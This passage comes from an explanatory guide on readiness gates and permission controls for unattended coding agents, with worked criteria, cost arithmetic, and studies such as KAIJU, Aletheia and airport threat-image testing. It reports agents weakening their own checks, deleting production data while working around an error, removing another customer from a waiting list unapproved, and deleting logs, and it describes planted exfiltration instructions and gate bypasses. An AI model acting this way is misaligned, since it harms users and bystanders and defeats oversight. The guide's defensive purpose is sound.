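This happened in a disposable test environment, so it caused just one task to fail, but the same check on a company's server could have destroyed the only copy of something. An agent that verifies its own work therefore needs either a separate copy to test or permissions that prevent it from deleting the original.

According to Anthropic's incident log, agents also sometimes skip or weaken checks. The agent should therefore not have permission to edit the gate or its results.

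### Inspecting the machine before acting

An agent can still do useful checking if it only looks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, describe such a gate in openJiuwen, a system from Huawei for agents that operate desktop programs. It has four steps:

1. The harness records the machine's starting state, including the installed programs, open windows and files on the desktop.
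2. A separate inspection run reads the task and the relevant notes on how each program works. It then examines the files, settings and programs that the task mentions.
3. It writes down what it saw and what it could not confirm.
4. It decides whether the task is feasible. It can end the task only if it gives both findings and a reason.

The harness then passes the notes to the agent that does the work. The notes help even when the answer is "feasible", because they show which facts are still uncertain.

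openJiuwen requires evidence for a refusal because a wrong refusal loses the whole task. For the same reason, the main agent still starts if the inspection reaches no verdict or fails to run.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the gate, the notes on each program and the record of the machine's state. They then ran 50 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of work on real desktop software. The full system solved all 50, and the reduced one solved 47.

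That difference is small. The agent identified all 14 impossible tasks among the 50 even without the gate, so the difference didn't come from recognising them. Of the three tasks it lost, one was a feasible image conversion that it wrongly declared impossible. In the other two, it missed a convention that the notes would have explained, such as which folder "the current directory" meant. Better information seems to have helped more than being able to refuse. But each version ran only once, and the researchers say that differences of one or two tasks are within normal variation between runs.

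The gate has two weaknesses that matter more on a live system. During the inspection run, the model has a command line that could change the system, and only its instructions prevent it from doing so. The harness also checks that a refusal comes with evidence, but not that the evidence is correct. A company could fix the first weakness by giving the inspection run a read-only credential, which would replace the instruction with an interlock.

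Even a perfect inspection would miss some problems. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes tasks that are infeasible from the start from "traps", in which an input looks usable but contains an obstacle that appears only during the work. On the overnight run, the new library might install and build correctly but lack a function that the last few files need. The agent then has to recognise the obstacle and stop, even though the run passed the gate at 11 p.m.

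Going ahead when in doubt makes sense for openJiuwen because its gate mainly prevents wasted work on a test machine. The same rule would be dangerous for a check that prevents harm. The overnight agent can start and report the problem in the morning if the inspection can't confirm which version of a settings file is current, but it should not start without confirmation that the backup is beyond its reach.

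## How should the criteria for starting be written?

Two engineers could check a seemingly clear criterion, such as "the backup is beyond the agent's reach", in different ways and get different answers. One might read the backup settings, while the other tries to delete a dummy backup with the agent's credentials. A company should decide how to check each criterion before the night of the run, while nobody is in a hurry.

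### A template for one criterion

A complete criterion has eight parts.

| Part | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The harm that could follow, and who would suffer it | People keep a check that prevents nothing |
| Evidence | Something observable, and where it comes from | The checker takes someone's word |
| Threshold | The value that separates a pass from a fail | Two people read the same evidence differently |
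| Decider | The script, model or person that gives the result | Everyone assumes that somebody else looked |
| Validity | How long the result holds, and which events cancel it | The agent starts on an old result |
| Failure | A hard or soft stop, and what to do if there is no result | A warning goes to a log at two in the morning |
| Lifting | Who may let the session start anyway | The person in a hurry overrules the check |
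| Record | Where to keep the result, the evidence and the reason for any exception | Nobody can compare the passes with the facts later |

Writing the hazard next to the evidence often reveals a mismatch. Baeldung's gate checks whether the build tool Maven is available by looking for a file called "mvn" in the folders where the system keeps its programs. It never runs that file, so an empty file with the right name would pass. The hazard is a build that doesn't work, so a successful build would be better evidence.

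The vague item "permissions are appropriate" takes more work. For the overnight coding agent, an engineer could make it testable in seven steps:

1. Name the hazard. The agent might find a credential that can delete production data, as happened at PocketOS.
2. Choose the evidence. A script searches everything the agent can read for passwords and tokens, and asks the hosting provider which tokens are active and what each one permits.
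3. Set the threshold. No credential within reach may change production data, and every other credential must be on a list of permitted ones.
4. Name the decider. The engineer approves the list in the afternoon, and the script compares it with what it finds at night.
5. Limit the validity. The result lasts ten minutes, and any new token or changed file cancels it.
6. Decide what failure does. The harness does not start the agent, and it treats a search that could not finish in the same way.
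7. Decide who may lift the stop. Only the owner of the system that the token opens may do so, for one session, with a written reason in a log that the agent can't edit.

The result no longer includes the word "appropriate". That judgement is now recorded in the list of permitted credentials, which a person can read and dispute.

### Pass, fail and unknown

A check can also end without an answer, for example if the hosting provider doesn't respond. Each criterion therefore needs three possible results, ordered from worst to best:

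fail < unknown < pass

If a gate has *n* criteria with results *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, its own result is the worst of them:

*G* = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

The gate passes only if every criterion passes, and it fails if any criterion fails. If no criterion fails but at least one is unknown, the gate's result is unknown, and the company needs a rule for what happens next.

When work can't be undone, a check with an unknown result should count as failed. One reason is that a missing result is often a bad sign, because the problem being checked for can also stop the check from finishing. Suppose 1% of sessions have an unusable backup, and the damage stops the restore test from finishing in 20% of them. In the other sessions, the test can't finish 2% of the time. The backup is then unusable in about 9% of the sessions where the test can't finish, nine times the base rate.

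If a session with that hazard costs $1,000 on average, starting on an unknown result has an expected cost of about $92, compared with $30 for a delay. If the work is reversible and the worst outcome is a wasted night worth $200, the expected cost of starting is about $18, so going ahead is reasonable.

If a session can start when a check's result is "unknown", anyone can bypass the check by making it time out. An agent could do this by accident, for example by changing a setting that the next night's check depends on.

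Baeldung's gate stops the run when evidence is missing. If the version-control program returns an error, the gate treats the error text as a wrong branch or uncommitted changes, so it gives a misleading message but still prevents the agent from starting.

When every criterion must pass, each one adds to the chance of stopping a safe session. If eight independent criteria each wrongly stop 0.5% of safe sessions, together they stop about 4%, or one in 25. A short list of criteria with precise evidence is therefore more practical than a long one.

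### Why averaging is unsafe

Larridin (2026), a software vendor, grades code repositories on their readiness for coding agents. Its product runs 84 pass-or-fail checks, grouped into five levels from "Baseline" to "Autonomous". To clear a level, a repository must clear every level below it and pass at least half of the checks that the product could evaluate at that level. The product must also have been able to evaluate at least half of the level's checks.

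Larridin leaves out checks that it can't assess so that they never count against the repository, which is the opposite of treating unknown as fail. Suppose a level has 12 checks. If Larridin evaluates six and the repository passes three of them, the repository clears the level with a quarter of the checks passed, even though three failed and six have no result.

Averaging also lets unrelated strengths make up for a dangerous weakness. Secret scanning, which looks for passwords and tokens left in code, is a level 4 check. A repository could fail it and still clear the level by passing checks such as test coverage and automatic release notes, neither of which limits what an agent can do with a token it finds. Automated rollback isn't checked until level 5, and a repository can reach that level without it.

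Some of the checks also test only whether something exists. For example, one checks whether a configuration file declares a working environment for the agent, without building or starting that environment.

Larridin's score describes how well a repository suits agents in general. An average is sensible for deciding what a company should improve over the next few months, but it is unsafe to treat "level 4" as permission to start a particular session.

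Criteria can combine a score with a veto. In *Gym-Anything*, an agent gets partial credit for the steps of a task it completes, but its score becomes zero if it cheats, for example by editing data files directly instead of using the program. A readiness report could likewise grade documentation and test speed on a scale while treating access to production data as a condition that nothing else can offset.

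### A hard stop that changed behaviour and delayed treatment

Hospitals have tested what happens when software blocks a drug order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals involving warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

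From August 2006, 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners were in one of two groups. In one group, the ordering system blocked the second drug and displayed a warning. A clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one type of pneumonia. In the other group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had done before.

The stop made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have set off an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

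The researchers also checked each month for harm from the stop itself and found four patients whose treatment it had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three. The ethics board ended the trial early. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from half the clinicians was ethical.

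None of the four patients had an infection or clot that the reviewers could trace to the delay. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says they went back to having a pharmacist call anyway. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the stop did more good than harm, because nobody had worked out how much bleeding it prevented. The trial is therefore weak evidence against hard stops in general, but much better evidence that a written procedure for exceptions doesn't guarantee that people get through it in time.

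Most alerts seem to do better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported improved prescribing. But the review also mentions that wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. A company that counts only the hazards its gate stops would miss this kind of harm.

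### When each kind of stop is right

Whether to use a hard or a soft stop depends on how much better people do when they can overrule the check. Let *q* be the share of stops that are real, which was 14% in the earlier example. As before, *hL* is the expected loss if a hazardous session runs, and *d* is the loss from delaying a safe one. With a soft stop, users uphold a share *a* of the real stops and a share *b* of the false ones.

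For each failed check, a soft stop costs on average

*q*(1 − *a*)*hL* + (1 − *q*)*bd*

The first term is for hazards that users wave through and the second is for safe sessions they hold back. A hard stop that nobody lifts lets no flagged hazard through but delays every safe session, which costs (1 − *q*)*d*. The hard stop is cheaper if

*hL* / *d* > [(1 − *q*) / *q*] × [(1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)]

If users can't tell real stops from false ones, *a* equals *b* and the last fraction is 1. The hard stop is then better if the expected loss is more than 6.2 times the cost of a delay, or 186 dollars, as before. If users uphold 90% of real stops and 10% of false ones, this threshold rises ninefold, to about 1,670 dollars.

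A soft stop is therefore right when the possible loss is moderate and someone who can judge the warning well is present, such as an engineer at the desk who sees that the test suite is running slowly. At two in the morning, when no one is there to read the warning, a soft stop doesn't hold the agent back, so the choice is between a hard stop and no stop.

In the Philadelphia trial, *d* varied between patients. Going without one of the two drugs for a while may have mattered little for most of them, but it was dangerous for a few. Agents' tasks vary in the same way. An agent migrating a library can wait a day. But if an agent is repairing an outage that costs the company $5,000 by the time someone clears a false stop, the hard stop is worth having only if the expected loss exceeds about $31,000.

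For urgent work, shortening the delay is usually better than softening the stop, which leaves the decision to the person under the most pressure. If a second person is on call and can lift a hard stop within five minutes, *d* stays small even during an outage, and someone who isn't fighting the outage makes the decision.

### Matching strictness to what the agent can do

The same fault is worth very different amounts of trouble depending on what the agent is able to do.

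| What the agent can do | What could go wrong | Suitable rule at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Read | It discloses a secret, if it can also send data out | A soft stop may be enough if there are no secrets and no outside connection |
| Write in its own copy | A night's work is wasted | The engineer may accept a fail or an unknown |
| Delete or overwrite the original | The only copy disappears | A hard stop, with unknown counting as fail, and a tested restore |
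| Affect other people | Someone who never agreed to the run bears the harm | No such ability in unattended runs |

An agent's effects on other people can be impossible to undo even if no data is lost. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A backup of the user's files would not have helped the other customer.

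Software can enforce such distinctions. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a harness that examines every tool call using four variables:

- Scope is the list of tools the agent may use. The model that plans the work doesn't even see the others.
- Intent is the highest level of impact allowed for this task. Whoever or whatever starts the task sets it, for example at 0 for a scheduled job that should only observe, 1 for normal operation by a person and 2 for an explicit override.
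- Impact is the level of the particular call: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The author of the tool sets it, and it can depend on the details of the call.
- Clearance is permission to touch the particular resource, which comes from a service outside the harness.

A call goes ahead only if the tool is in scope, the service gives clearance, and

impact ≤ min(intent, the tool's own limit)

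This rule also requires every condition to hold. If a user asks an agent to delete a file in a task with intent 1, the harness blocks the deletion, which has impact 2. No response from the clearance service counts as a refusal. The model can't change any of the four variables, so persuading it to attempt a deletion doesn't make the deletion possible.

The impact scale is the weak point. It has no level for effects on other people, so a tool's author has to decide whether sending an email counts as 1 or 2. A command-line tool is even harder to rate, because running a script looks like one action but the script may delete things. If the author rates that call as a write, it passes the intent check, and only the clearance service can then stop it.

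When KAIJU blocks a call, the model sees only a general error, which prevents it from learning the rules by trial and error. The harness then looks for another way to do the job and has no option to ask the user. This could be risky, since the agent at PocketOS caused the damage while working around an error. Guerin and Guerin apply the same checks to every replacement call, so the design is safe only if those checks cover every route. Their main experiments measured speed and task completion, so they provide little evidence about whether the design is safe.

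The company can set scope and intent before the agent starts, and the readiness gate can confirm both and check that the clearance service is responding. The impact and clearance checks then apply to each call as it happens, including in the hours after 11 p.m., when the gate's own results are getting old.

### Removing a permission instead of guarding it

Wherever the task allows it, removing a permission is better than checking that the agent won't misuse it. A script can confirm the removal by trying the action and checking that it fails, whereas ruling out misuse requires someone to predict eight hours of the agent's behaviour. The script has to run on the real system, though, because the interlock in the Bedford jet had passed only a review of its drawings.

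Often nobody knows which permissions a task needs. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) find out by removing permissions. Their method examines the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. An attacker can plant requests in such a file, such as an instruction to upload an archive to an outside computer before finishing the task.

In their main example, the task is to rename a function. The planted upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the outside computer. The agent first does the task with all three permissions, then repeats it three times from the original project, each time with one permission missing. The instruction to upload stays in place, so only the agent's access changes.

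A permission counts as unnecessary if the renamed function passes the same tests with and without it. The method also checks that removing the permission reduced the agent's access. If the agent can still read the archive because it has permission to read the whole folder, a successful run doesn't show whether the task requires access to the archive.

The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the experiment and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost 22 cents. The experiment used the same small renaming task and the same model throughout, so the figures may not hold for larger jobs. The earlier base-rate problem also applies. If 1% of files were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 22% of the flagged files would be malicious.

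Such results can mislead in two ways. If an agent has two editing programs and needs only one, either can be removed, but removing both would make the task impossible. A failed run also doesn't prove that the agent needed the missing permission, since it may have failed for another reason.

An engineer can apply this idea to the overnight run. In the afternoon, the agent updates one small part of the code in a disposable copy, first with all its permissions and then with one permission removed at a time. If the update works without the database password, the engineer withholds the password from the overnight run. A final trial removes all the apparently unnecessary permissions at once, to deal with the editing-program problem. If a later file does need the password, the company loses part of a night's work, which is far less serious than losing a database.

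### Two published lists against the template

The environment audit in *Gym-Anything* covers several parts of the template well. A separate agent decides each item from screenshots, logs and files, without trusting the agent that built the environment, and the builder has to correct whatever fails. Validity is less of a problem than in a company, because each practice task starts from a reset environment. The thresholds are harder to transfer to a live system, as five of the eleven items show.

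| Audit item | Enough for a practice environment | What a live system would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Application running | The program shows its normal screen | Proof that it is the test copy and not the live one |
| Data files not empty | There is something to work on | Proof that the data is current, and that another copy exists |
| No results from earlier runs | The folder is clean | The owner's agreement before anyone cleans it |
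| Output folders writable | The agent can save its work | A limit on where else it can write |
| Network available if needed | The agent can connect | A list of the only places it can reach |

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a ten-question checklist for organisations that plan to use agents. Each question comes with advice on how to satisfy it, and five of them concern the time before deployment.

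| Question, in short | Evidence the advice would produce | What a start criterion would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Do you record everything the agent does? | A searchable log of its reasoning, tool calls and observations | A test entry that reaches tonight's log, which the agent can't edit |
| Do you know how agents fail in your field? | A review of sample runs with experts, and a list of critical failures | A rule for which failures prevent a start |
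| Have you defined acceptance criteria? | Written criteria for correctness, safety and compliance | The numbers, and proof that the agent meets them |
| Have you tested the whole process in a realistic copy? | Results, side effects, delays and error rates | A pass mark, and an expiry when the model or tools change |
| Do you have human oversight and a way to roll back? | A list of decisions that people must review | A successful restore, and the name of the person who can stop the run |

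A company could honestly answer "yes" to the third question even if its agent has failed every criterion, because the question is only whether the criteria exist. The advice on the fifth question covers how to divide decisions between people and the agent but includes no test of the rollback.

The other five questions concern monitoring runs, collecting users' reports, correcting failed runs, saving lessons for later and reporting how thorough the testing was. They are reasonable for a company to review, but the answers can't be used to decide whether tonight's session may start. For failed runs, Huo and colleagues suggest trying to recover, for example by having the agent reflect and retry, before rolling back or calling a person. That advice needs a limit, because trying to recover first is fine after a failed test but dangerous if the failed step was a deletion.

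Neither list is bad. Huo and colleagues wrote theirs for a decision that managers make once per project, and it covers matters that a nightly script cannot check. A company can use it to decide whether to deploy an agent at all, then turn its questions about logs, testing and rollback into criteria for each session.

### What official guidance adds

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is firmer than either list on what an agent should be able to do, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

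Several of the recommendations for deployment correspond to parts of the template:

- Organisations should set agents to stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. This is the rule that unknown counts as fail.
- Policies should define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, which helps to settle who may lift a stop.
- Access and independence should increase in stages, and shrink again after failures.
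- Agents should have no write access to logs and no power to change their own privileges.
- Organisations should prepare and test a procedure for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once. In one of their scenarios, a company grants a scheduling component broad access at start-up and never checks it again. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using the old approval to reach customer accounts. The company therefore needs checks on each request as well as a start gate.

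In another scenario, an agent that installs security updates has broad permission to write files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agent needed write permission for the updates, but only in certain places.

The guidance contains few thresholds, which is understandable in a document for every kind of organisation. Each company has to decide how old a restore test may be and what "low-risk" means. Replacing a software library is not low-risk if the agent can reach the production database, but it probably is if the agent works in a separate copy without that access.

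### A complete gate for the overnight run

The following gate has eight criteria. Five cover the six conditions from the original start-up check, with the branch and uncommitted work combined into one. The other three cover the request, outside connections, and stopping and logging.

| Criterion and hazard | Evidence and threshold | Decider | Result lasts | Who may lift a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
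| 1. Working copy: the agent builds on the wrong code or mixes its edits with a colleague's | A fresh, separate copy matches the version named in the job settings and has no unrecorded edits | Script | Until the copy changes | Engineer |
| 2. Build: a missing tool wastes the night | The project builds from scratch in the agent's environment | Script | One hour | Engineer |
| 3. Tests: nobody can tell what caused a later failure | Tests that the agent can't edit all pass, apart from failures on a dated list | Script | Until the code changes | Engineer |
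| 4. Request: the agent does the wrong job | The request names both libraries, the folders in bounds and when to stop; every question from the agent has an answer | Engineer, with a colleague | Until the request changes | Nobody; rewrite the request |
| 5. Credentials: the agent finds a token and damages live data | A search of all readable files and their history, and the provider's token list, show nothing beyond the permitted list | Script | Ten minutes | Owner of the system the token opens |
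| 6. Connections: the agent affects live systems or other people | Attempts to reach production, send email and push code to the shared server all fail | Script | Ten minutes | Head of operations |
| 7. Recovery: a deletion becomes permanent | A test restore has succeeded, and the agent's credentials can't delete a dummy backup | Script | 24 hours | Owner of the database |
| 8. Stopping and logging: a bad run continues unnoticed | The person on call answers a message, the time limit stops a trial run, and a test entry reaches a log that the agent can't edit | Script and person on call | One night | Nobody; find another person or repair the fault |

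If any check fails, the agent does not start, because the engineer is about to go home. For the first three criteria, the engineer may override a failure or accept an unknown result, since the worst outcome is that the agent wastes a night working in a separate copy. For the other five, an unknown result counts as a failure. Anyone who overrides a failure gives their name and a reason, and the exception ends with the session.

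The script runs the slow checks first and checks credentials and connections last, which shortens the time between check and use where it matters most. The harness does not start the agent if any result has expired.

On Tuesday the session passes. The automatic restore succeeds at 3 p.m. An hour later, the engineer and a colleague review the request. The agent has asked whether to remove some settings that other teams' programs still read, and they tell it to leave those alone. At 10:45 p.m. the script makes a fresh copy, builds the project and runs the tests, which all pass. The person on call replies to a message, and the time limit and the log work. The credential search finds one token, which can only download software packages and is on the permitted list. The attempts to connect to production, send an email and push code all fail, as they should. The last result arrives at 11:04, and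 the harness starts the agent a minute later.

Wednesday's session fails the gate, so the harness doesn't start the agent. That afternoon, a colleague added a deployment script to the project containing a hosting token that can delete databases. The search finds the token, so criterion 5 fails. The previous restore test is now more than 24 hours old, and the backup service hasn't responded to the new one, so criterion 7 is unknown. The other six pass. Larridin's rule for a level would instead exclude the unknown result and score the session at six of seven checks, or 86%.

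The engineer runs the restore test again at 11:20, and this time it succeeds. The token is still a problem, because deleting the script from the agent's copy would leave the token in the project's history. Criterion 6 passed, so the agent probably couldn't use the token from its environment. The engineer can fairly give that as a specific reason for an exception, but the decision belongs to the owner of the hosting account, who is asleep. The library work isn't urgent, so the run waits until Thursday. In the morning the owner revokes the token, which anyone else with access to the project could also have used.

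## How can an operator tell whether a gate still works?

On Wednesday the credentials check stopped the overnight run, so the engineer knows that the check can catch at least one kind of bad token. Most nights provide no such evidence. If a gate passes every session for a year, there may have been no hazards to find, or the gate may have stopped working.

### What a year of passes shows

Suppose a check looks for a hazard that is present in one session in 1,000. It catches 80% of cases and never stops a safe session. Over 250 sessions a year, the chance that it works and still never stops anything is

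(1 − 0.001 × 0.8)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 82%

A broken check that passes everything will always go a year without a stop, and a working check has an 82% chance of doing the same. If the engineer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the check is broken, a year without a stop raises that only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12%.

A long run of passes is stronger evidence that a check has changed if the check often gives false alarms. The check in the earlier example, with a 1% base rate and a 5% false-stop rate, stops about one session in 17. It would pass 100 in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so a run that long probably means someone has broken the check or fixed its false alarms.

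Regular stops don't prove that a check catches hazards. If the same check could no longer detect any real hazards, it would still stop 5% of safe sessions, and its pass rate would rise only from about 94% to 95%.

### Planting hazards

A company can test the check by planting a seeded hazard, a harmless imitation of a real one. For the overnight gate, it could use these:

| Criterion | What to plant | What keeps it harmless |
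|---|---|---|
| Working copy | An unrecorded edit | The copy is disposable |
| Request | A request that doesn't say which folders are in bounds | The harness is set not to start the agent |
| Credentials | A token in an old version of an unrelated file | It opens only an empty test account |
| Connections | An open route to a server labelled as production | The server is a dummy |
| Recovery | A damaged backup | It is a copy, and the real backup is elsewhere |

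The agent should never start from a seeded session, even if the gate passes it. The harness can run the gate, record the result and end the session. A separate script can then remove the planted token and confirm that it is gone. A forgotten token could stop a real run later, and staff who keep finding old test tokens may assume that the next real one is also a test.

A few planted hazards are enough to detect a broken check, because a check that catches 80% of hazards would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time. A script can examine a planted token just before each real session, so the company would learn of a complete breakdown the same night.

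Estimating the miss rate takes many more. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the usual 95% upper limit:

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

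| Result | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| No misses in 10 trials | 26% |
| No misses in 60 trials | 5% |
| One miss in 60 trials | 8% |
| No misses in 300 trials | 1% |

The trials have to differ from one another. A script usually returns the same result for the same token, so planting one token 60 times is a single trial. The company needs 60 tokens of different types, in different places, and the limit applies only to hazards that resemble them. If every planted token is in a settings file, a perfect score is little evidence that the gate would catch a token in an unrelated script, like the one at PocketOS.

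It also helps to plant harmless lookalikes, such as an expired token or a permitted one with "production" in its name. Without them, a check that stops every session would get a perfect score.

### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have long tested staff this way. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an image. If it had, the screener examines the X-ray again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Schwaninger and Wales point out that the principle is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

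In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted images into 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, and whether the scores predict how well screeners find real objects.

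At first, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The rest was measurement error, partly because some people happened to get harder images. If reliability is *r*, using *k* times as many images raises it to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Doubling the number of images would therefore raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

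By the last six months, the test needed 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The average hit rate had risen over the four years, so more screeners were scoring near the maximum and the test could no longer separate them well. They may have become better at the job or come to recognise the stored images. The researchers advise replacing easy images as the average hit rate approaches 90%.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In nearly 1,200 baggage tests, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on inserted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% on the images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

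One likely reason is that some inserted images are too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial, which could make the method less effective. A planted token named "TEST_TOKEN" would have the same fault.

Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no inserted image. An engineer who questions a suspicious token and learns that it isn't a test could likewise assume it's harmless. The message should therefore say that the token may be real and that the session can't start until someone has investigated it.

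Planting hazards in 3% of the 250 runs an engineer approves each year gives seven or eight trials, so reaching 100 would take 13 years. A company with 40 such engineers would get 300 trials a year, which is enough to judge its approval process but not any one person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling data and using a large set of representative threats.

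Planted hazards may also improve people's performance, because a hazard that appears more often is easier to notice. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them with planted hazards. A company should also tell its engineers that it plants them, but not on which nights.

### Other signals

Planting hazards tests what a gate can catch, but not how people treat it on ordinary nights. Five other measures help show this, although each can be misread.

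| Signal | How to measure it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Sessions with no valid gate result, or that started against it, as a share of all sessions | A rise may mean that the gate is too slow or that urgent work has increased |
| Time spent on approval | Time from when the evidence appears to the click | Two seconds is too short to read a page of permissions, but two minutes doesn't prove that anyone read it |
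| Share of stops overridden | Overrides divided by stops, for each criterion separately | A high share may mean false stops or hurried users |
| Share of overrides later regretted | A random sample of overrides, judged by someone who doesn't know how the session ended | A high share means that users are dismissing real hazards |
| Agreement with independent observation | A random sample of passes, checked again by another method | Disagreement points to rubber stamps, outdated results or a faulty check |

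To measure how often people bypass the gate, an operator needs a count of all sessions from a source outside the gate, such as the model provider's billing records. Sessions that bypass the gate leave no entry in its log, so a bypass rate calculated from that log alone could be zero even when half the company is avoiding the gate.

The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of overrides people regret. In the earlier example, 14% of stops were real. If users override stops at random, about 14% of their overrides will be mistakes. If they uphold 90% of real stops and only 10% of false ones, that figure falls below 2%, even though they still override nearly four in five stops. In the first case, the company has to help its users judge warnings or replace the soft stop with a hard one, while in the second it should fix the false alarms.

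"Regretted" should mean that the session ought not to have started, whether or not it caused harm. If one hazardous session in 100 causes harm, a company that counts only the harmful ones will miss 99% of the bad overrides.

An operator can detect a large problem by repeating a small sample of checks. If half of a gate's recorded passes were false, roughly as in the Copenhagen checklist records, rechecking five passes at random would reveal at least one false pass 97% of the time.

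Operators should also watch for rules that block necessary work. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which agents check the proofs in statistics papers by translating them into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The agents work unattended for hours. A permission file allows the system's own scripts and blocks everything else, including network access and changes to the paper.

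After each session, the controlling program counts the blocked commands in the transcripts. If the file blocked commands that should have run, the program stops instead of starting another session. Without this check, one badly written rule could spoil a night of sessions. The count takes almost no effort, and a company could do the same for its overnight agent.

She and Wang also looked for the opposite problem, agents reaching things they shouldn't. The answers were stored outside the project, and the permission file denied access to them. A script searched 443 transcripts with 11,341 tool calls for signs that an agent had opened the answers or used the network, and found none. This is good evidence that the agents didn't cheat, but weaker evidence that the block works, because the agents may never have tried to get past it. Deliberately trying to open the answers would test the block directly.

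### When the gate isn't running

A policy can look correct to the person who wrote it and have no effect on the agent. GitHub lets companies set rules for its coding assistant, Copilot, in a file called managed-settings.json. One of these rules can prevent users from turning on bypass mode, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*. On 25 September 2026, GitHub added a validator for these files. Its reason, quoted in *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, was that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced."

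Claude Code has a similar file, and Anthropic's *Managed settings* documents what happens when something is wrong with it.

| Problem | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The file isn't valid JSON, the text format it requires | Refuses to start |
| The file is missing | Runs without it |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and no other source supplies a policy | Starts every session without the file's rules, and records the failure |
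| A higher-ranked source also supplies a policy | By default ignores most of the file without a warning, though a status command lists it as skipped |
| A setting that can only restrict the agent has an unreadable value | Usually applies the restriction |
| The minimum program version is unreadable | Ignores that requirement |

A typing error that makes the whole file unreadable is therefore safer than a file in the wrong folder, because the error stops everyone until someone fixes it, while the misplaced file lets everyone work without the rules. Some updates have made small errors less dangerous. For example, before version 2.1.283, an invalid value in the sandbox rules could make Claude Code drop all the rules except those about credentials.

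Claude Code has an option that makes it refuse to start if its sandbox isn't available. If the option's value is unreadable, Claude Code ignores it, so that a typing error can't stop sessions throughout a company. A company that depends on the sandbox therefore needs a separate check that the sandbox is running.

A valid file may also fail to reach every agent. GitHub warns that if a company distributes the file itself, any computer that doesn't receive it is unrestricted. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) extended the settings to its desktop app and cloud agent, and described any client outside the policy as a gap. Convective adds that the desktop app's local sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines.

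GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the policy when a user signs in and then refreshes it hourly. So an agent can work under old rules for up to an hour after a change. Rules can also loosen gradually if too many people can edit them, so GitHub recommends regularly reviewing who has that access.

Convective advises companies to start a fresh session after every policy change and check which rules it loaded. It also suggests keeping a script that tries to break each rule, for example by reading a forbidden folder or contacting a blocked website. The script should run in the same place as the real agent, since a rule that holds on an engineer's laptop may not hold on a cloud server.

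For the overnight run, the harness should require a recent gate pass for that session, so the agent stays idle if the gate crashes or never runs. An operator can find sessions that bypassed this check by comparing the gate results with the provider's usage records each morning.

### When to delete a check

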